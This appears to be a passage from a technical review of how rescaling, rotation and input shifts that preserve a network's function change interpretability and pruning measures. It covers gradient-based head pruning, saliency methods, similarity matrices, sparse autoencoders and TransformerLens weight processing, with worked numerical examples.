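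In *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether sharpness predicts generalisation better when considered alongside a measure of the model's complexity. Jiang and co-authors had combined sharpness and weight size in a single formula, which gave rank correlations with generalisation of only 0.360 and 0.398. Cheng and colleagues kept sharpness and complexity separate, looked for pairs of trained models in which one was both flatter and simpler than the other, and counted how often that model generalised worse.

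One study paired four measures of sharpness, all invariant under rescaling, with four measures of complexity. Suitable pairs explained generalisation well in most settings, but not all. Measuring how much the loss rises after a sizeable change to the weights often worked much better than measuring the curvature at the minimum, which sometimes failed. Both kinds of measure are invariant under rescaling, so invariance alone does not make a measure informative.

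The most robust measure of complexity used only the network's outputs on a fixed set of inputs, so no function-preserving change can affect it. Rescaling does change the total size of the weights, but that measure still worked well for models trained by SGD with weight decay, because training that way makes the size less arbitrary.

Other changes to the weights may also alter sharpness without changing the function. *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability* (2026) raises the possibility that Muon, a recent optimiser, incidentally tends to produce some of these changes. If so, comparing the sharpness of networks trained by different optimisers could be misleading even after correcting for scale.

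### Gradients as a measure of importance

Engineers use gradients to judge which parts of a network are important, for example when deciding which attention heads to prune. But rescaling a weight by c divides its gradient by c, so a large gradient may not mark an important part of the network.

Kim tested how often this changes practical decisions. In each audit, Kim gave every attention head in a trained model a different scale factor, multiplying the queries by it and dividing the keys by it, or doing the same with the values and outputs. After confirming that the predictions were unchanged, Kim recomputed the gradients and compared the decisions based on them.

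Suppose we score a head by the combined length of its gradients with respect to the query and key weights, g_Q and g_K. Multiplying the query weights by c and dividing the key weights by c changes the score to

√(g_Q²/c² + c²·g_K²).

A head with two gradients of length 3 scores 4.24, and a head with two gradients of length 1 scores 1.41. Rescaling the second head with c = 5 changes its gradient lengths to 0.2 and 5 and raises its score to 5.00, so it now ranks first.

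The score has a minimum of √(2·g_Q·g_K) but no maximum. Kim uses this to prove that equivalent networks can produce any ranking of the heads if none of the gradients is zero. To get a given ranking, we choose target scores in that order, all above the largest of the heads' minimum scores, and solve for each head's c. Kim did this on one layer of DistilBERT, a small language model, and exactly reversed the ranking of its 12 heads. The scale factors were between 0.159 and 4.53, and no prediction changed.

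The main test consisted of 66 audits of single layers in models trained on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks. In the median audit, only one of the three heads with the largest gradients was still in the top three after rescaling. This overlap of 1/3 is not much better than chance, since two random sets of three heads out of 12 share a quarter of their heads on average.

### Two versions of one model, pruned differently

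Kim then ranked all the heads of a model together and removed the 15 per cent with the smallest gradients. The effect was largest in ELECTRA, a language model trained here to classify film reviews as positive or negative. It was 95.18 per cent accurate before pruning. Removing 22 of its 144 heads reduced its accuracy to 50.92 per cent with the original weights, which is close to guessing, but only to 94.84 per cent with the rescaled weights.

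The two selections differed in only four heads. Pruning removed every head in the last layer with the original weights, but kept two of them with the rescaled weights. The original weights gave the worse result, so the scale that training produces is not necessarily the right one for measuring importance.

This was the largest gap in 14 such audits, and the scale factors ranged from 0.125 to 10. The next table shows how the range of factors affected two other models. Its middle column gives the average overlap for DistilBERT over 324 audits, and its last column gives the difference in accuracy between two pruned versions of RoBERTa on a paraphrase task.

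| Scale factors | Overlap of the top three heads | Accuracy gap after pruning (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 2 | 0.787 | 17.89 |
| 0.25 to 4 | 0.605 | 18.38 |
| 0.125 to 10 | 0.512 | 19.85 |

The effects varied by task. On film reviews, with factors between 0.5 and 2, pruning still removed different heads from RoBERTa, but the accuracy gap stayed below one point.

Even these mild factors create more imbalance than ordinary models have. A factor of 2 changes the ratio between the sizes of the query and key weights fourfold. In eight public models, the largest ratio was 1.19 for queries and keys and 1.43 for values and outputs. Balancing the weights exactly would require factors between 0.837 and 1.077. Three rounds of further training on film reviews left the imbalance in DistilBERT almost unchanged.

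One of Kim's tests indicates how much such a small imbalance can affect pruning. Kim pruned RoBERTa in four rounds on the paraphrase task, once with its original weights and once after balancing them. The final accuracy was 89.22 per cent with the original weights and 88.24 per cent with the balanced ones, a difference of four test examples. The large gaps are therefore evidence that gradient scores can mislead, but not that they usually do so in models that have not been rescaled. The risk is greater when an earlier step, such as quantisation, has already rescaled the model.

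### What restores agreement

Three remedies made the top three heads identical in all 66 audits:

- Rescale each pair of weight matrices to equal size before computing the gradients.
- Multiply the size of each block of weights by the size of its gradient, so that the scale factors cancel.
- Remove each head in turn and measure how much the model's outputs change. This needs no gradients, but it requires running the model once for every head.

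After balancing, the original and rescaled versions were also pruned identically in all 14 audits of whole models. The versions can agree on a poor choice, however. On the paraphrase task, Kim also removed the heads with the *largest* gradients in four rounds. Without balancing, the original version ended at 68.63 per cent accuracy and the rescaled version at 82.11 per cent. After balancing, both ended at 68.63 per cent.

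Private training limits each example's influence by shortening any gradient longer than a threshold. Rescaling the weights moved a median of 20.8 per cent of examples across that threshold. The privacy guarantee stays the same, but the model would learn differently.

Balancing does not make importance scores well defined when components can mix. LoRA adapts a large model by adding a product BA of two narrow matrices to a weight matrix. The product is a sum of r terms, each made from one column of B and one row of A, and some methods drop the terms that seem least important. Any invertible r × r matrix can mix these terms without changing their sum. Kim proved that, if r is at least 2, such mixing can give any chosen term any size above a fixed minimum. The importance of a single term is therefore not a property of the adapted model. Kim also gives a score for the whole product that mixing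 does not change, but this score cannot rank the terms.

Rescaling can still have little practical effect. In six trained LoRA adapters, it changed which quarter of the terms pruning would remove, but the median difference in accuracy was 0.34 percentage points on one task and zero on the other.

### Activation variance

Variance-based pruning scores units by their activations instead of by weights or gradients. It removes the units whose outputs vary least across a dataset. To compensate, it multiplies each removed unit's average output by the unit's outgoing weights and adds the results to the next layer's biases. A unit that always outputs 3, for instance, can be replaced exactly this way.

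Rescaling a unit by λ multiplies the variance of its output by λ², so this ranking is arbitrary too. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (Asiaee, 2026) multiplies the variance by the squared length of the unit's outgoing weights, which rescaling divides by λ², so the product stays the same. If a unit's output h has average h̄ and its outgoing weights are a, replacing h by h̄ changes the next layer's weighted inputs by (h̄ − h)·a. The average squared length of this change is this product, the variance of h times ‖a‖².

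| | Variance | Outgoing weight | Variance × squared outgoing weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A | 4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Unit B | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Unit B rescaled by 3 | 9 | 1 | 9 |

Pruning by variance alone would remove B if done before rescaling and A if done afterwards. Pruning by the corrected score removes A in both cases. The corrected score also stays the same when an always-active unit's bias is moved into the next layer, because adding a constant to an output does not change its variance.

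Asiaee tested the scores on the last hidden layer of two image classifiers, rescaling the units by random factors between 0.01 and 100 and keeping half of them each time. Asiaee measured agreement by dividing the number of units kept both before and after rescaling by the number kept in at least one case. Random choices would give about 1/3. For a small convolutional network, agreement was 0.346 with variance, 0.359 with weight size and exactly 1 with the corrected score.

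Whether the invariance is exact depends on the next layer. Asiaee's proof rescales only the unit in question, and in these tests the next layer is the output, whose scale is fixed. If the next layer is hidden, its units can be rescaled too. Suppose that A and B have equal variance and outgoing weights (1, 3) and (2, 1), with squared lengths 10 and 5. Rescaling the first receiving unit by 10 changes the weights to (10, 3) and (20, 1). The squared lengths become 109 and 401, which reverses the ranking. A score that measures the change in the network's final output would avoid this.

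The two scores performed similarly on networks that had not been rescaled. After pruning a vision transformer and training it further, Asiaee found accuracies between 84.50 and 85.30 per cent for all methods, compared with 84.62 before pruning. Random pruning gave the highest accuracy. Further training can hide a poor choice of units, so good accuracy afterwards is weak evidence that a score measures importance well.

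### Shifting the inputs

Attribution methods score each part of an input, such as a pixel in an image, by how much it contributed to the output. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) tested whether these scores change when someone adds a constant m to the inputs and uses the earlier shift rule to cancel it in the first layer's biases.

Suppose a unit computes 2x₁ + x₂ from two pixels, where 0 is black and 1 is white. If we subtract 1 from every pixel, black becomes −1 and white becomes 0, and we must raise the bias from 0 to 3 to keep the output the same. For example, an image with a white first pixel and a black second pixel gives an output of 2 in both versions.

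| | Original pixels | Shifted pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Input | (1, 0) | (0, −1) |
| Gradient with respect to the input | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Gradient × input | (2, 0) | (0, −1) |
| Gradient × (input − black) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |

The plain gradient is the same in both versions because it measures the effect of a small change to a pixel, and adding a constant does not alter such changes. Multiplying the gradient by the input makes the score depend on the constant, so the method assigns importance to the white pixel in one version and the black pixel in the other.

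Kindermans and colleagues found the same pattern in a ReLU network that classified handwritten digits with 98.3 per cent accuracy. They also tested integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a straight line from a reference input to the actual input and multiplies it by the difference between the two. The attributions changed after the shift when the reference was all zeros, but stayed the same when it was a black image recomputed from the smallest pixel value in the shifted data.

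One possible reply to the objection is that keeping zero as the reference changes the comparison. Zero meant black before the shift and white after it, so the image is compared with a black image in the first case and a white one in the second, and the scores should be expected to differ. If the reference is shifted by the same constant m as the data, the constant cancels, because (x + m) − (x₀ + m) = x − x₀.

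However, the reference has to shift by all of m. Kindermans and colleagues also added a checkered pattern, which changes some pixels more than others. A uniform reference image set to the smallest pixel value does not shift with this pattern, so the pattern appeared in the attributions. An image from the dataset would shift with it, as would the average image. Subtracting the average from the data before it enters the network also works, because this removes any constant shift.

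A change of units changes some importance scores but not others. In the earlier temperature example, the unit's weight was 0.5 per degree Fahrenheit and 0.9 per degree Celsius, so even the plain gradient depends on the scale. Multiplying the weight by the difference from a reference temperature gives the same score in both units. With a reference of 80 °F, a temperature of 90 °F scores 0.5 × 10 = 5. In Celsius the difference is about 5.56 degrees, and the score is again 0.9 × 5.56 ≈ 5.

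## Interpreting hidden activations and learned features

Interpretability researchers study a network's hidden activations to learn which inputs a layer responds to in similar ways, how many directions it uses and which features it has learned. Their descriptions may be about the network's computation, or only about the coordinates in which the network stores it. We can find out which by changing the coordinates, keeping the function fixed and checking whether the description changes.

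### Similarity between hidden activations

Researchers often summarise a layer with a similarity matrix, in which each entry is the dot product of the layer's activations on two inputs. Neuroscientists also use such matrices to compare networks with brain recordings.

Suppose unit A outputs 1 on each of two inputs, while unit B outputs 2 on the first input and 0 on the second. If we rescale A and compensate in the next layer, the network's function stays the same, but the cosine similarity between the two inputs' hidden activations changes.

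| Factor for unit A | Activations on the first input | Activations on the second input | Dot product | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (0.1, 2) | (0.1, 0) | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 1 | (1, 2) | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.45 |
| 10 | (10, 2) | (10, 0) | 100 | 0.98 |

Cosine similarity divides the dot product of two vectors by the product of their lengths. This cancels a scale factor shared by all units, but not one applied to a single unit. The dot-product similarity matrix is a sum of one matrix per unit, and rescaling a unit by λ multiplies its matrix by λ².

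### The same function with unrelated geometries

Theiss and colleagues investigated how far this freedom goes, starting with networks that learn XOR. The inputs are the four points (±1, ±1), and the label is 1 if the signs differ and 0 if they agree. Of 1,000 networks with two hidden ReLU units, 296 reached almost zero loss. They formed two families, one based on the difference of the inputs and the other on their sum. With convenient scales, an example of each is:

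- Difference network: y = 2·ReLU(x₂ − x₁) − ReLU(x₂ − x₁ + 2) + 1
- Sum network: y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 2) − 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 1

Both networks output 1 where the signs differ and −1 where they agree. But the two networks compute different functions, because at (0, 0) the difference network outputs −1 and the sum network outputs 1.

If we add a third hidden unit, ReLU(10x₁ + 10x₂ + 20), to the difference network and give it an outgoing weight of zero, the similarities change but the function stays the same.

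| Pair of inputs | Difference network | Sum network | Difference network with the extra unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1) and (1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (−1, −1) and (−1, 1) | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| (−1, −1) and (1, 1) | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| (1, −1) and (−1, 1) | 0 | 4 | 400 |
| (1, −1) and (1, 1) | 0 | 8 | 800 |
| (−1, 1) and (1, 1) | 8 | 8 | 808 |

The extended network computes the same function as the original difference network, but its similarities have a correlation of −0.02 with that network's and almost exactly 1 with those of the sum network, which computes a different function. Theiss and colleagues produced the same effect by adding such a unit, duplicating it and rescaling both copies.

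They proved that the known symmetries of a network with one hidden layer can change its activations only by adding, duplicating or scaling features, or by reversing these steps. A feature here means one unit's outputs across all the inputs. Each hinge where the function bends must keep at least one unit, but other features can be added or removed.

Wider networks can therefore have a larger range of similarity matrices. For P inputs in general position, which requires at least P − 1 input dimensions, function-preserving changes can bring the correlation with any reference matrix as close to 1 or −1 as we like. This takes at most P(P − 1)/2 − 1 extra units, or 4,949 for 100 images. So a close match between a wide network and a brain recording is weak evidence that they compute the same thing, unless we know why training produced that network rather than an equivalent one.

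One possible rule is to choose the parameters with the smallest sum of squares, which weight decay favours. The extra unit above then gets incoming weights of zero, and the last column of the table is again proportional to the first column of similarities. Each hinge contributes in proportion to the total strength of its bend, which the function determines.

Theiss and colleagues give two conditions under which this rule leads to a unique similarity matrix. First, dividing each hinge's bend between units active on its two sides must be enough to reproduce the function's linear remainder, without any units for other hinges. Second, for a network with one output, the vectors of incoming weights and bias, one per hinge, must be linearly independent. All six types of XOR solution meet both conditions. The result applies to networks that reach the minimum, and a trained network may stop well short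 of it.

Minimising the size of the activations and outgoing weights instead can also give a unique matrix, but sometimes there is no minimum. If a network computes ReLU(x − 2) and we test it only on −1, 0 and 1, its unit always outputs zero. We can then enlarge the incoming weights and shrink the outgoing weight indefinitely.

### Counting components

Rotating a whole layer leaves every dot product between its activation vectors unchanged but can affect other summaries. Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, tested a count of components by rotating the residual streams of language models and adjusting the surrounding weights to compensate.

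Principal component analysis finds the directions in which activations vary most, and the eigenvalues of the activations' covariance matrix give the variance in each direction. Parallel analysis is a method for deciding how many of these components to keep. It shuffles each coordinate's values separately across tokens, which destroys the correlations between coordinates, and then counts the leading components whose variance exceeds what the shuffled data usually produces.

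A rotation does not change the eigenvalues, but it changes how the variance is spread over the coordinates, which affects the shuffled data. Suppose all the variation lies in one direction, with a variance of 9. If this direction is the first coordinate, shuffling only reorders the tokens, so the shuffled data also have a variance of 9. The real component does not exceed this value, so the count is 0.

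Rotating the activations so that the direction becomes (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) gives the coordinates variances of 4, 4 and 1. Shuffling breaks the correlations between them, so the largest shuffled eigenvalue is usually not far above 4. The unshuffled eigenvalue of 9 exceeds this, so the count is 1. Karasan proved that the count is certain to change in this way with at least 40 tokens and the usual 5 per cent cut-off.

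The experiments used the component count in a score for whether a retrieved passage contains the evidence needed to answer a question. They made 75 comparisons, covering five models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters, three sets of questions and five rotations per model. The rotated models produced the same tokens as the originals in Karasan's checks. But in the median comparison, rotation changed the component count for 79 per cent of passages and the final decision for 26 per cent. Most changes in the count were small, typically about 2 components out of 39.

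New random shuffles without a rotation changed none of 1,200 decisions, so chance does not explain the effect. The effect could also have come from dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation, which depends on the choice of coordinates too. Karasan therefore ran a control that subtracted each coordinate's average but skipped this division. Rotation then left the eigenvalues of the unshuffled data the same, so only the shuffled reference could change the count, and it changed 1,141 of 1,200 counts.

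Two alternative scores based on dot products changed by less than one ten-millionth. They also distinguished the two kinds of passage about as well as the original method, with median scores of 0.697 and 0.712 compared with 0.703, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Karasan proved that no reference made only from the activations can keep each coordinate's distribution, respect all rotations and still remove the correlations, so a better way of shuffling would not have solved the problem.

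These results concern rotations. Rescaling single units would change the alternative scores too, because it changes dot products. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation would cancel the rescaling but make the scores depend on rotation again. Invariance to rescaling matters for hidden ReLU units, while invariance to rotation matters for the residual stream of a model with RMSNorm.

### Scale and threshold in sparse autoencoders

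Many researchers look for features with a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network with one wide hidden layer, trained to reconstruct a model's activations x from a few active features. An encoder computes the feature activations f, and a decoder turns them into a reconstruction x̂:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc), x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec.

Column i of W_dec is the direction dᵢ that feature i adds to the reconstruction. Training minimises the squared error of x̂ plus a sparsity penalty, commonly an L1 penalty proportional to the sum of the feature activations.

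Each feature is a ReLU unit, so we can rescale it without changing x̂. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) point out in *Jumping Ahead* that, without a further constraint, training can use this to lower the L1 penalty while leaving the features no sparser. Suppose a feature has activation 6 and a direction of length 1. Dividing its encoder weights and bias by 100 and multiplying its direction by 100 reduces its activation to 0.06 and its penalty by 99 per cent, but the reconstruction and the number of active features stay the same.

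One remedy is to fix the length of every direction at 1. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) traces this remedy to a 2023 paper by Bricken and co-authors. Another is to penalise fᵢ‖dᵢ‖ instead of fᵢ. This product is the length of the feature's contribution to the reconstruction, and it equals 6 both before and after rescaling.

Some sparse autoencoders replace ReLU with JumpReLU, which outputs z, the weighted input including the bias, if z exceeds a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. Because z already includes the bias, θ is an additional parameter and not just the bias with the opposite sign. It must be rescaled together with the weights and bias. For example, a unit with θ = 2 and z = 1 is off. Multiplying its weights and bias by 4 gives z = 4, which switches it on unless θ is also multiplied by 4.

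The threshold θ means little on its own, so it is useful that *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which trains both ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders, reports an initial feature norm of 0.5 as well as an initial threshold of 1.0.

We cannot remove a JumpReLU unit's threshold θ by lowering its bias. The next table compares a JumpReLU unit with θ = 2 to a ReLU unit whose bias is lower by 2, with and without a compensating constant in the next layer.

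| z | JumpReLU with θ = 2 | ReLU(z − 2) | ReLU(z − 2) + 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The lower bias switches the unit off at the right inputs but makes its output too small when it is on. Adding 2 in the next layer corrects this but makes the output wrong when the unit is off. As *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) explains, a ReLU unit's threshold determines both when it switches on and the point from which its output is measured. JumpReLU has a separate parameter for each.

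This is useful because z is often slightly positive when a feature is absent. JumpReLU can set these small values to zero without underestimating the feature when it is present. On a finite dataset, θ can still move between two neighbouring values of z without changing any output.

Rescaling also affects how JumpReLU units learn. Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate the gradient for θ from examples on which z lies within a small, fixed distance of θ. If we multiply a unit's incoming weights, bias and threshold by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10, the function stays the same, but z is ten times as far from θ on every example, so fewer examples contribute to the estimate.

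The language model's coordinates may also affect which features an autoencoder learns. Rotating the residual stream preserves distances, so a rotated autoencoder reconstructs the activations equally well. But if an autoencoder is trained on hidden ReLU units, multiplying one unit's output by 10 makes errors in that unit count 100 times as much, so training may find different features in an equivalent model.

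Fixing all the scales would still not make the features unique. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) note in *Position* that several sparse decompositions can have similar values of the training objective. A low reconstruction error and a small penalty are therefore not enough to show that an autoencoder has found the model's own features.

### Preparing a transformer for circuit analysis

Circuit analysis traces how particular attention heads and units produce a behaviour. Researchers often remove some of the arbitrary choices in the weights first. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing module*, part of a software library for this kind of research, makes four such changes by default:

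- It folds the gains and offsets of normalisation layers into the weights and biases that follow.
- It centres the weights that write to the residual stream, so that each vector they add has a mean of zero.
- It centres the weights that produce the logits.
- It moves the value biases of all heads into one output bias for the layer.

These reparametrisations help because the original weights can be misleading. For example, a weight of 0.1 that follows a gain of 20 has twice the effect of a weight of 1 that follows a gain of 1. The library's explanatory note, *further comments*, argues that it never makes sense to treat the gain and the next weight matrix as separate objects.

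Centring the logits removes contributions that have no effect on the probabilities. If a head adds 5, 5.1 and 5 to the logits of three tokens, it seems to make all of them much more likely. After centring, the contributions are −0.03, 0.07 and −0.03, which shows that the head only slightly raises the probability of the second token relative to the others. Models with RMSNorm need different settings, because RMSNorm does not subtract the mean.

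None of these steps removes the division by the standard deviation in layer normalisation. The note suggests treating this division as scaling by a constant for most questions. This approximation becomes less reliable when the circuit contributes a large part of the residual stream.

Folding also leaves the bases inside attention heads free. The TransformerLens documentation calls queries, keys and values "somewhat arbitrary", because only the products W_QᵀW_K and W_O W_V determine what a head does. TransformerLens has an experimental option that replaces each pair of matrices with a standard pair with the same product. In models with RoPE, replacing the query and key matrices this way generally changes the function the model computes.

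One can infer an attention head's role from products of its weight matrices, without running the model. Bento measures how much a head's score matrix changes with the distance between tokens, relative to its size at distance zero. This measure does not depend on the choice of basis inside the head. In four language models, it correlated at between −0.55 and −0.74 with scores on a test for induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. The ten strongest induction heads in each model were among the 30 per cent of heads with the lowest values.

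The measure describes what a head's weights allow, so a head with a high value may still attend without regard to position on a given input. It can also change if all of a query's scores shift by the same amount, but Bento expects weight decay to keep such shifts small.

Products can also connect parts of a model that are further apart. In 2026, researchers writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread broke a one-layer transformer down into "virtual weights" between its tokens, positions, features and logits. A change of basis between two endpoints cancels out in a virtual weight, but if an endpoint is a feature whose scale can be chosen freely, the weight still depends on that scale. They also scored each weight by the size of its effect on the model's outputs, which is a way to compare weights without relying on their raw values.

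### Must explanations be invariant?

Karasan argues that a statistic can describe a model's function only if it has the same value in every equivalent version of the model. The best argument for this is that a function-preserving change works like a controlled experiment. The inputs and outputs stay fixed, so a statistic that changes must depend on the coordinates.

Some methods are designed to meet this standard. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (Kutomanov, 2026) describes a ReLU unit by the set of inputs on which it is active. Rescaling cannot change this set, but flipping the unit does.

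In *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) go further and propose defining interpretability itself by symmetries. They argue that informal definitions give us no way to test whether a model is interpretable, whereas we can check whether a symmetry holds. Their symmetries mostly relate a model to its user. One requires that a user who receives a translated input can predict the model's translated output. Because this condition involves only inputs and outputs, we cannot use it to check whether an explanation of the weights depends on their scale.

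Invariance alone does not make a quantity useful, since a score that equals 7 for every network is invariant but useless. Joshi and colleagues ask that a quantity have the same value for explanations that the evidence cannot distinguish and different values for those it can. They also object that focusing on symmetries that suit human understanding could hide structure that affects a model's behaviour but is not invariant under them.

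In their view, how much an explanation must determine depends on its purpose. If the purpose is to classify activations into two groups, any invertible linear change of coordinates is harmless, because a straight boundary between the groups stays straight. But editing a particular piece of knowledge may require identifying individual components.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a way to test whether two models share an interpretation without writing that interpretation down. They consider two interpretations equivalent if all their possible implementations are equivalent, and they give conditions based on the similarity of the models' representations. The XOR example suggests caution in choosing the similarity measure, since some measures give very different values for networks that compute exactly the same function.

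One reason to pay attention to a trained network's actual coordinates is that hidden units are a much less arbitrary basis than the coordinates of the residual stream, because their activation functions rule out most mixing.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the hidden units of a language model's feed-forward layers can be as sparse a basis as the features of sparse autoencoders. About 100 units were enough to control whether the model made verbs agree with their subjects. In another task, small groups of units represented intermediate steps, such as finding the state a city is in, and changing their activations changed the model's answer. These findings are an argument against requiring invariance under arbitrary mixing of units, but they are compatible with requiring it under rescaling and reordering, because switching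 off the same units has the same effect in every rescaled or reordered version of the model.

Networks that compute the same function can still respond differently to further training, noise and rounding, so predictions about these responses must take the actual weights into account.

The coordinates may also contain evidence about how training works. Researchers have found similar representations in separately trained networks, and one proposed explanation is that harder tasks can be solved in fewer ways. Theiss and colleagues reply that this need not be true if networks grow along with their tasks, because extra units make more representations possible. In that case the function alone cannot explain the similarity, which may arise partly because training tends to favour some networks over others that compute the same function. Researchers who study only invariant quantities could miss the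 evidence for this.
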